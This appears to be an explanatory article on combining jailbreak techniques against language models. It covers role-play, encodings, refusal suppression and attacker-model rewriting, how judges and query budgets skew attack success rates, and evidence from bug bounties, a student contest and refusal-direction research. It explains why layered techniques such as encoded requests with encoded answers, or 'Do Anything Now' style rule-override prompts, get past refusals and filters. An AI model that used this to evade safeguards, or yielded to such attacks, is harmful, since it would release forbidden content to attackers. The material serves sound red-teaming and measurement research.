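# Combining several jailbreak techniques in one attack on a language model

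## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime or a weapon. The language model under attack is the target model. Some jailbreaks use one technique, such as translating the request into a rare language, but many use several. A jailbreak that uses two or more techniques together against one request is a combination attack, and each technique is a component. In February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited the public to try to break a Claude model with special safeguards. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play scenarios and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Measuring whether a combination of such techniques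 achieves more than its best component would alone is less straightforward than it appears from the published percentages.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse late in training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model receives incomplete passages and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Much of this text comes from the internet, so the model may pick up toxic material. Some developers then train it to imitate answers that paid workers wrote to sample prompts. In the last stage, preference learning, people score or rank alternative answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. The standards are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model learns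 to refuse from the harmlessness standard, under which an answer that declines a dangerous instruction should rate higher than one that follows it.

Preference training makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble those in the preference data. It does not delete what the model learned in pre-training or make other outputs impossible.

A response can also fall between refusal and compliance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training method behind OpenAI's GPT-5. The method penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct and indirect helpfulness. A model trained this way may respond to a doubtful request with a partial answer that nobody could act on. A scoring method needs a rule for such answers, which are not refusals but are hardly successful attacks.

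Anthropic and OpenAI also place separate filters around their models. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. Anthropic trained its first filters on synthetic examples, which it generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content and then translated and restyled to resemble known jailbreaks. It tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The filters reduced the attack success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%, and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. A success rate therefore applies to the whole system, and a rate measured on an unfiltered model is of little use for predicting the rate for the same model behind filters.

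Filters that read the request and the answer separately can miss harmful exchanges. If the request establishes that a harmless phrase stands for a chemical reagent, an answer that uses the phrase looks innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an exchange classifier, a separate model that reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful exchanges. Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though two cases are too few to estimate the ratio reliably. In a later version, a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that this reduces the extra computation to roughly 1%.

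OpenAI also layers trained refusals, classifiers and offline abuse detection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an attacker with a chat window can do

The attacker in this literature usually has ordinary chat access. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes an attacker who can type anything into the chat but cannot see the model's weights or training data, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the conversation) or rewrite earlier messages. Peláez-González and colleagues add that a chat user cannot write the start of the model's answer and have the model continue from there, whereas someone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can. These limits vary with the service. For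 example, participants in Anthropic's public test often set up their role-play through the system prompt.

Within these limits, the attacker can adapt by reading a refusal, revising the wording and trying again. The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker may make on one request. Monitoring limits this budget in practice because, as Anthropic points out, a provider can look for users who repeatedly set off its filters and investigate them.

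### The technique families

Techniques that work in the same way form a technique family. Role-play puts the request in a fictional setting or asks the model to play a character. DeepInception, for example, nests stories within stories. Encoding and translation change how the request is written but keep its meaning. They may use a cipher, a standard computer encoding such as Base64, or a language in which safety training is likely to be sparse, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. This family also includes replacing sensitive terms with code words.

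Two other families of techniques restrict the form of the answer. Format and style constraints require a form that doesn't fit the model's usual professional refusal, such as JSON or prose without long words. Refusal suppression, as Wei and colleagues call it, forbids the apologies and disclaimers that refusals usually begin with.

An attacker can also include many invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests in the prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used twenty such exchanges. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with something harmless and asks for a little more at each turn of the conversation. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version inside nested fiction, where a series of questions steers the story towards the forbidden content.

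Machine-optimised strings look like gibberish. A program searches for a sequence of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when attached to the request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the model's internal gradients, so an attacker with only a chat window must compute the string on another model and hope it also works on the target. Other attacks use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

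Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks of several of these kinds to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, two failure modes of safety training. For measurement, it matters more that the families change the model's answer in different ways, because some of those changes make scoring less reliable.

### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the target model gives the forbidden answer. Suppose a test has *m* requests and allows up to *n* attempts on each. A judge, who may be a person or a model, marks every answer as a success or a failure. Then

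attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m,

where sᵢ is 1 if at least one answer to request *i* counts as a success, and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe, it suggests a share of attacks, while the quantity is a share of the attacker's goals.

A jailbreak's measured success depends heavily on the judge. In an invented example, an attacker uses a jailbreak to send ten harmful requests, once each, and gets the following responses.

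| Answer | Requests | Success if any non-refusal counts | Success if only a correct and useful answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | no | no |
| Gibberish, or the request in other words | 3 | yes | no |
| On topic, but vague or wrong | 3 | yes | no |
| Correct and useful | 2 | yes | yes |
| Attack success rate | | 80% | 20% |

Wei and colleagues used a standard between these two. They counted any on-topic answer, regardless of quality, because they were interested in how attacks get past refusal. By that standard, the success rate for the ten answers above is 50%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

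In real tests, the gap between two judges' success rates can be wider than in the invented example. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. One judge checked only that the answer contained no listed refusal phrase. Another, the language model Qwen3-30B, rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Translation into low-resource languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the phrase check, the highest rate of the eight attacks, but in only 4 (2.7%) by the Qwen3 judge, the lowest rate. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

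The differences between judges may not be simply a matter of some being more lenient than others. A third judge in the same experiment, a fine-tuned classifier, accepted 94 of the 150 translation cases but found no successes for DeepInception, where the Qwen3 judge found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers, so their data cannot be used to determine which judge was wrong in a given case.

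Human labels do exist for an older set of attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote the criteria that the Qwen3 judge followed. Their score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing earns nothing, exactly like a refusal. The researchers compared nine automated judges with the median rating of five human labellers on 1,361 answers. Matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1; their own rubric overstated it by 0.012. Phrase matching also got the order wrong. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394), so a researcher who used it to pick the strongest attack would have done worse than chance. Part of the reason is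 that jailbreaks often degrade the answers they obtain.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. In their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric points as the answer of a model without safeguards.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is

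TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that is equally accurate on two equally safe systems can still make one look less safe than the other. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it leans towards false alarms on the first system (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3), the measured success rate is 60%. If it misses more successful attacks than it falsely flags on the second (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16), the measured rate is 46%, a difference of 14 points. The same can happen when comparing two attacks on one system, especially if they combine techniques. Adding an encoding to a role-play, for example, changes what the answers look like and, quite possibly, how often the judge errs.

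### One attempt or any of n

The table above covers one attempt per request. Suppose the attacker instead sends each of the ten prompts five times, and the stricter judge finds 9 useful answers among the 50, with 5 of the requests getting at least one. The any-of-5 success rate is then 50%, although only 18% of the answers were useful and the rate on the first attempt was 20%.

A jailbreak that fails once may succeed on a later attempt because chat models normally choose their words with some randomness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392.

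Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success on a Llama 2 model for their method, which varies the model's randomness settings, and 31% for GCG. Huang's method was allowed 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while the GCG figure was based on a single answer, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge accepted at least one answer. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. This second comparison is rough because the judges differed and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, but it suggests that the jailbreak does not account for the whole 88%.

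Nguyen and colleagues found something similar under ordinary settings. When they tried each of 50 plain requests once on Llama 2, none succeeded. After 100 attempts at each, the Qwen3 judge marked at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

Converting a single-attempt success rate into an any-of-n rate requires knowing how success is distributed over the requests. An average of 10% may mean that each request succeeds one time in ten, in which case 50 attempts will break nearly all of them. It could also mean that one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do, in which case the rate stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. Adaptive attacks complicate the conversion further because each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent.

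Rankings can turn over for this reason. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and 32% for DeepInception, with up to 25 answers per request for rewriting and one for DeepInception. When they allowed each at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. (They also cut the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the budget alone does not account for the whole reversal.)

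Attempts can also use different jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks against GPT-4o, and the best one averaged 0.74 on their score. Picking whichever of the 37 worked best for each request raised the average to 0.95. If a combination attack is found by searching many candidates and counting any hit as a success, the fair comparison is with an equally long search over single techniques.

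## How several techniques are put into one attack

An attacker can combine techniques in three ways: nest them, so that each transforms the output of the one before; write several instructions side by side in one message; or have a second language model rewrite the request until the target model complies. The method affects any comparison between a combination and its parts, because some methods allow one technique to remove another before the prompt reaches the target model.

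### Nesting, and why the order matters

Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, gives the most exact account of nesting. He treats an encoding as a function *f* that turns one string of text into another. With three encodings, the attacker computes

g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))),

where *s* is the original text. The innermost function acts first. In Huang's illustration, f₁ translates the text into German, f₂ replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and f₃ turns the result into Morse code. Whoever wants to read the result has to undo the layers in the opposite order:

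g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t))).

The original text can be recovered exactly only if every layer is reversible, meaning that no two texts give the same output. Deleting the vowels is not reversible, since "pat", "pet" and "pit" all become "pt". If the chain includes a layer like this, the reader has to guess at the original text, even if every other layer can be undone exactly.

When an attacker encodes the request, the target model has to decode it before it can answer. The attacker can also ask for an encoded answer and decode it afterward. The layers on the answer have to be reversible too, because an answer that passes every filter is useless to the attacker if it cannot be turned back into plain text. Huang wrote an encoder and a decoder for each of 20 transformations, so a program can process the answers without human correction. He did not always require an exact match. For example, decoded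 text may differ from the original in capitalization, and his decoders for JSON and similar formats accept some variation because a model may make up its own field names.

Even when each layer is harmless by itself, applying the layers in the wrong order can destroy the message. For example, the sentence "Tea at four." is still recoverable if it is changed to lower case and then encoded in Base64. If it is encoded first, changing the result to lower case corrupts it, because Base64 is case-sensitive.

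| Order | After the first step | After the second step | What decoding the Base64 gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, then Base64 | tea at four. | dGVhIGF0IGZvdXIu | tea at four. |
| Base64, then lower case | VGVhIGF0IGZvdXIu | vgvhigf0igzvdxiu | 12 bytes, of which only one, a "w", is an ordinary character |

In the first order, the sentence loses only a capital letter. In the second, the change of case damages the code, because Base64 uses upper-case and lower-case letters as different symbols. The encoded sentence has 15 letters, each of which could have been upper or lower case, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different strings become the same lower-case string. For a sentence this short, a program could try them all, but an ordinary decoder returns gibberish.

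Huang's sampling rules reflect the same problem. They put Base64 and binary code after any layer that works on words, because these encodings leave no words to work on, and they put document formats such as JSON last. Some clashes are milder because the message survives. For example, Morse code has no capital letters, so it erases an earlier layer that alternated upper and lower case. The attack still runs, but with one fewer component than described.

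That kind of loss is common when a language model writes the layers. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) built twelve rewriting steps, which a model carried out by following written instructions. They applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests, feeding the output of the first step into the second, and used classifiers to check whether the final prompt still showed traces of both. The classifiers were right about 92% of the time on 266 hand-labelled prompts. When the first step scattered symbols through the text, most pairs produced no prompts with both traces. Encrypting the text first often had the same effect. Steps that changed the argument instead of the characters survived much better. Pairs that included a false claim about what is acceptable kept both traces in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. In the set for DeepSeek's model, the median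 pair kept both traces in only 134 prompts.

This probably happens because the model performing the second step can barely read the text it receives, so it either cleans the text up or fails to build on it. A test reported as "encryption plus paraphrase" may have measured only one technique, so Bugnot and colleagues compute a pair's success rate only over the prompts in which both components are still present.

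A paraphrase or a fictional frame has no inverse in Huang's sense, and doesn't need one, because the target model can read the result as it is. The paraphrase or frame only has to preserve the attacker's request.

### Instructions side by side

A simpler method is to place instructions next to each other. The message might assign a persona, set a rule for the format of the answer and then make the request, without any part changing the text of another. Peláez-González and colleagues describe such hand-written jailbreaks as a request that the model would normally reject plus one or more secondary objectives, and cite earlier work in which adding objectives raised the chance of success. These prompts usually have a gap for the request, and filling it automatically can produce broken grammar, which may lead the model to misinterpret the task.

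Peláez-González and colleagues also have a narrower category, "mixed attacks", for combination attacks whose components exploit different weaknesses of training. A persona combined with a cipher is a mixed attack, but a persona combined with an order not to refuse is not, because both of those components exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse.

The techniques combined in a prompt may be hard to separate. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) draws on an existing collection, WildJailbreak, in which each prompt merges a plain request with tactics such as a commanding tone, a misleading pretext or a ready-made opening for the answer. These three tactics can all fit into two sentences. The researchers had a fine-tuned language model name the tactics in each prompt, then pooled the names for use with requests from other datasets. Because the labels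 are a model's interpretation of the text, they may not match what the prompt's writer had in mind.

Components can also be placed in different parts of the input. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes the system prompt, the earlier messages (which an attacker can invent if the service permits), the user's main message, the definitions and results of software tools, and any follow-up messages. The location may change a component's effect, because models treat the system prompt as more trustworthy than a user's message and sometimes give tool results more authority too.

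The collection has 67 components. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which contain the harmful request and can be used alone. One is an invented technical document with a gap for the model to fill. Another 21 are augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, which support the request without containing it. The rest are 17 transformations, such as encoding text or converting it into images, and 6 follow-ups with fixed wording. Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up.

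Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation because chains of them tend to produce prompts that the models cannot parse. Huang chained encodings and explained each step to the target model in the prompt, but a single randomly chosen chain seldom worked. On this evidence, instructions are easier to combine than encodings, because a model can usually follow another instruction but is more likely to misread the request with each added encoding.

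Many attacks combine nesting with instructions placed side by side. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers used a program that encoded each test question with a cipher, then placed the encoded text inside a template written in plain language. The order matters here too, because if the program had also encoded the template, the model would have had to recognise and break the cipher without any instructions for doing so.

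### Rewriting by a second model

An attacker who rewrites a prompt repeatedly does not have to choose the components in advance. A second language model, the attacker model, writes a version of the request and sends it to the target model. If the target model refuses, the attacker model suggests why the attempt failed and writes another version. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes two well-known methods of this type. PAIR refines the prompt in something like a conversation, while TAP follows several lines of revision at once and abandons the unpromising ones. Genetic algorithms, a related approach, alter and splice together prompts from a population and keep those that score best.

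This differs from nesting because it uses feedback. Timm and colleagues call an attack "dynamic" only if it queries the target repeatedly and adapts, so they count a single rewrite by a model that never sees the target's response as static. By that standard, the model-written chains of Bugnot and colleagues are also static, because each step runs once and in a fixed order.

A rewriting loop may add a fictional setting in one round and drop it three rounds later. The final prompt can contain several techniques, but nobody chose that combination, so someone has to identify the techniques afterwards. Another run might end with a different combination. The method also uses up the query budget, because each revision requires another answer from the target model.

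### What each layer contributes

Most components of a combined attack serve one of three purposes, however the attacker joins them. Some supply context. A persona, a story or a claim of authority changes what the request appears to be for, and a series of invented exchanges makes compliance look like the established pattern. Others disguise the request. An encoding or a rare language may put it into a form that safety training hardly covered, and may also hide it from a filter that looks for suspicious wording. Others control the form of the answer. An instruction to begin with a particular phrase makes the usual opening of a refusal less likely, and an instruction to answer in code can hide the answer from an output filter.

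One jailbreak in the collection that Zhu and colleagues tested combines several components that depend on one another. It buries an encoded request in random data, gives the model the persona of a decoder and asks for the answer in a second encoding. Without the persona and its instructions, the model might not detect that there is a message to decode. If the answer came back in plain text, an output filter could catch it even though the request had gone undetected. Encoding the answer, in turn, achieves nothing if the model refuses the request.

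One component can do more than one job. For example, a request to complete a half-written technical document provides an innocent context and also dictates the form of the answer. Classifying components by job therefore helps explain why an attacker adds each one, but is less useful for counting them.

### What experienced attackers submit

The same collection includes attacks by people who were trying to defeat real safeguards. Zhu and colleagues assembled 28 jailbreaks to measure how much accuracy models lose under attack. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, five came from expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes, and eight were already public. They withheld the full templates but gave each jailbreak a short description and one or more labels for its mechanisms.

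Seventeen of the 28 attacks have at least two mechanism labels, and five of those have three. Of the 20 attacks from the bounty programme and the expert testers, 14 have at least two labels, compared with 3 of the 8 public ones.

| Mechanism label | Jailbreaks with the label | As the only label | With other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding or cipher | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Prompt injection (text posing as instructions or records from the system) | 12 | 3 | 9 |
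| Output obfuscation | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Persona manipulation | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Machine-optimised prefix or suffix | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Many invented exchanges | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Personas and disguised answers never appear alone, which fits the idea that they mainly support other techniques. Encoding occurs in 14 of the 17 jailbreaks with several labels, and in seven of those 14 the attacker also disguises the answer.

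The labels probably understate how much jailbreaks combine techniques. One jailbreak puts a Base64 request inside a story about a hacking competition and explains how to decode it, but has only the encoding label. Another adds a second encoding on top of a word cipher, and both layers count as one mechanism. A third adds harmless questions as a distraction but has no label for them.

However, the 17 out of 28 is not an estimate of how often attackers in general combine techniques. Zhu and colleagues chose the jailbreaks for variety, and bounty programme participants are attacking a system that has already stopped the simple approaches. Jailbreaks with more labels were also not reliably better at evading Anthropic's classifier. The researchers tried each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests. The most successful, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, has only one label, for placing a machine-discovered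 string in front of the request. Between 92% and 100% of its queries got past the classifier, depending on the target model. A few jailbreaks with two labels also did well, but most of the collection got almost nothing through.

### What students tried in a contest

Giarrusso and colleagues recorded both failed and successful attacks by much less experienced attackers. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Some of the nine tasks were to elicit content such as ethnic bias, private data or information that could cause physical harm. Others were to make the model reveal a secret word or its system prompt, or break an arbitrary rule that the organisers had put in that prompt. The students produced 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial messages in each, and succeeded in 185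 (13.6%).

The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, using seven technique families and two extra categories. A conversation with techniques from two families appears in two rows of the table.

| Category | Typical content | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | Strings already known from machine searches | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning | False premises, invented examples, gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
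| Impersonation and fiction | Role-play, stories, innocent pretexts | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Long, complicated or distracting prompts | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Instructions that compete with refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that a special mode is active | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
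| Encoding and obfuscation | Ciphers, rare languages, altered spelling, rewording | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | The plain request | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Most conversations received several labels. Role-play was the most common technique in the combined attacks (331 occurrences), and in 240 of those the model had to play an imaginary AI. The next most common were instructions to ignore earlier rules (244) and innocent-sounding pretexts (240).

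Encoding was common in Anthropic's collection but rare in the contest, where it had the lowest success rate of any family. A small model may be unable to decode a request that a larger one can decode easily. The attackers in the bounty programme also had filters to get past, which gave them a stronger reason to disguise their requests.

Conversations that used any technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, against 6.4% for plain requests, so the techniques appear to have helped. It is much less clear that combining them helped. The table's counts imply that conversations using a technique drew on an average of 1.87 categories, and the successful ones on 1.81. Successful attacks therefore did not use more categories than attacks in general, although this count misses combinations of techniques within a category.

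Some techniques worked well alone. Gradual escalation succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations where it was the only technique, and special trigger phrases succeeded in 12 of 41. The most effective pair combined a prescribed opening for the answer with a mixture of legitimate and harmful aims, and succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But combined attacks that used the prescribed opening succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, so there is no sign that adding the mixed aims made it more effective.

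These figures also depend on which tasks students used each technique for. Students succeeded 48% of the time at making the model break the arbitrary rule, far above the overall rate, so a technique they happened to use often on that task would look effective in general. Giarrusso and colleagues therefore leave the task out when they rank composite strategies. "Do Anything Now", a widely shared family of prompts that combines a fictional frame with instructions to disregard the rules, then ranks first. It succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 53%.

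Even with more data, counts like these would record what attackers chose to do, and those choices were related to how likely the attack was to succeed. A skilled participant may combine more techniques and also write each of them better, which would make combinations look more effective than they are. Someone whose first attempt fails may keep adding techniques to a hopeless request, which would make combinations look less effective than they are.

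Random assignment removes this difficulty. For 1,000 of their attacks, Timm and colleagues had a program choose the augmentations, the transformation and the follow-up at random, then compared success rates with and without each component. Several components made almost no difference to the success rate or lowered it. The experienced attacker who designed another 500 attacks for the study had left those components out.

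## Why a combination can work when each part fails

Adding a technique is more likely to help if it removes whatever was still stopping the attack. Research on why safety training fails gives some idea of what that might be.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These aims can conflict, and Wei and colleagues call the resulting weakness "competing objectives". An attacker exploits it by writing a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two aims.

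One such attack tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues suggest that it works in two steps. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. The model is then unlikely to refuse, because refusals seldom follow such openings in the pre-training text. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, which a refusal can easily follow, GPT-4 complied with 2 of 32 harmful requests instead of 7.

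Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training. A model can learn to read Base64 from internet text without seeing a harmful Base64 request in safety training. It can then answer such a request but has not learned to refuse it. A more capable model can therefore be open to attacks that fail on a weaker one. GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions, whereas the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave unclear replies.

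Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness. Safety training may include some harmful requests of a certain kind, but too few for the model to refuse reliably when the input changes slightly. This description fits attacks that use machine-optimised strings.

Techniques that fail separately may work together if they exploit different weaknesses. An encoded request may get past the model's learned refusals, but the model may still refuse after it decodes the request and writes the harmful words in plain language. An instruction about how the answer must begin makes that late refusal less likely. The same instruction may fail on a plainly worded request because the harm is too obvious, and encoding the request makes the harm less obvious. A second encoding would probably add less, since it exploits the same weakness as the first.

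Two components can complement each other even if they belong to the same family. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 3 of 32 requests, and when they asked only for an encoded answer, it complied with 2. With both, it complied with 11. They infer that the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse, so encoding the answer removes a cue that remains when only the request is encoded.

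These explanations are hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two failure modes explain why a single technique might work, but not how the effects of several add up. There are at least three possible explanations for that.

### Separate checks, a threshold or overload

A combination can work when each part fails if an attack has to get past several separate checks and each part weakens a different one. In an invented example, two independent checks each stop 95% of harmful requests, so a plain request gets through 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Component A lets 80% of requests past the first check, which raises the success rate to 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. Component B does the same at the second check and also reaches 4%. Together they reach 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Combining A with another component aimed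 at the first check would reach at most 5%, because the second check would still stop 95% of requests.

If a model has input and output filters, this account follows from how the system is built, because either filter or the model's own refusal can stop an attack. It is less clear whether anything similar happens inside the model.

The model may instead compute something like a suspicion score for each request and refuse if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a request scores 10, the threshold is 5 and each component subtracts 3. One component lowers the score to 7, so the model still refuses, but two lower it to 4, and the model answers. The attacker can use any components that together bring the score down to 5 or below. A more alarming request that starts at 13 would need three components, while one component that subtracted 6 would be enough for the original request. A real threshold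 would probably be less sharp, so each component would occasionally succeed alone.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) propose the overload explanation in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a small study by a security company. They attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by combining a comparison of good and bad answers, an expert persona and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They think the model has limited capacity to track which instructions take priority, and that each extra task uses up some of it until the model's safety judgement gets worse. If they are right, adding a demanding but harmless task should also help the attacker.

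| Added to a component that fails alone | Separate checks | Threshold | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component that does a different job | Helps if it disables the remaining check | Helps if it lowers the score enough | Helps if it takes up enough capacity |
| Another component that does the same job | Helps little | Helps if the reductions add up | Helps if it adds enough work |
| A harmless but demanding task | Does not help | Helps only if it happens to lower the score | Helps |

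Shida and colleagues did not test the last row. They never replaced a component with harmless work of similar difficulty, and they did not examine the model's internals. The comparison and the self-rating together also did as well as all three elements, which overload could explain only if two tasks had already used up the model's capacity. Their second explanation is that safety training covers each element but not the mixture. This is mismatched generalisation applied to the combination, and it does not require a limit on capacity.

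Some of the older attacks that Wei and colleagues tested come closer to providing the missing control. One placed the harmful request inside one of several harmless writing tasks and succeeded on nearly half of the requests, but the surrounding task also disguised the request. Another began with a harmless task and cancelled it after the request. GPT-4 complied with 6 of 32 requests, compared with 1 without a jailbreak, while Claude v1.3 complied with none. A third attack reversed the rules in a refusal-suppression prompt so that they invited apologies instead of forbidding them. The number of instructions stayed about the same, but the number of successes fell to zero. The content of the instructions clearly mattered, although rules that invite an apology are not neutral.

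### Evidence for a shared refusal signal

Researchers can test these accounts more directly on open-weight models by recording activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. A list of this kind can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction in that space that corresponds to refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones and subtracted:

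r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They then erased this direction while the model was running. If *x* is an activation and *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

which removes the part of *x* that lies along *r̂* and leaves the rest alone. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing one direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones; one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

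The threshold account requires a quantity like this, one that largely controls refusal and that different techniques could each reduce. But the result does not rule out separate checks. Several checks inside a model could feed into one refusal signal, and suppressing that signal would then prevent refusal no matter which check was triggered.

If there is a common quantity, different jailbreaks should change the activations in similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on four open models with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each of the more effective types, they measured how the jailbreak shifted the activations from those for the plain request, and averaged the shifts into a "jailbreak vector". The vectors were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and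 0 means unrelated ones).

The researchers then subtracted one type's vector from the activations during previously successful attacks of all types. On average, between 0% and 14% of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same length was subtracted. The vectors were also effective across the two failure modes, so a vector from a competing-objectives attack could block an attack based on mismatched generalisation.

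This favours a threshold on a shared signal, though not decisively. Strengthening one of several separate checks might also stop an attack that had slipped past the others. Some of the similarity could arise because every vector was computed by comparing an elaborate prompt with a short, plain one.

Ball and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest threshold account, in which the score is just how harmful the request appears. Most successful jailbreaks weakened the model's internal signal for harmfulness, but the size of the drop did not match the success rate. The two types that tended to weaken it most, which mixed the request with harmless writing tasks, were not the most successful. On Qwen 14B, a villainous persona weakened it relatively little and succeeded 97% of the time. Even a threshold account would not predict a strict correlation, because the drops were averaged only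 over successful attacks, all of which would be below the threshold. Still, the persona's success suggests that something other than perceived harm was involved.

Later work also suggests that the single-direction account of refusal is too simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises experiments in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal.

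*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. But steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In use, then, the directions behave rather like a single control, which is still compatible with a threshold for refusal.

### Registering harm and refusing are different steps

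*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for more than one mechanism. They examined activations in three open models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. After the formatting tokens, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the formatting tokens reduced the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 96% to 59%.

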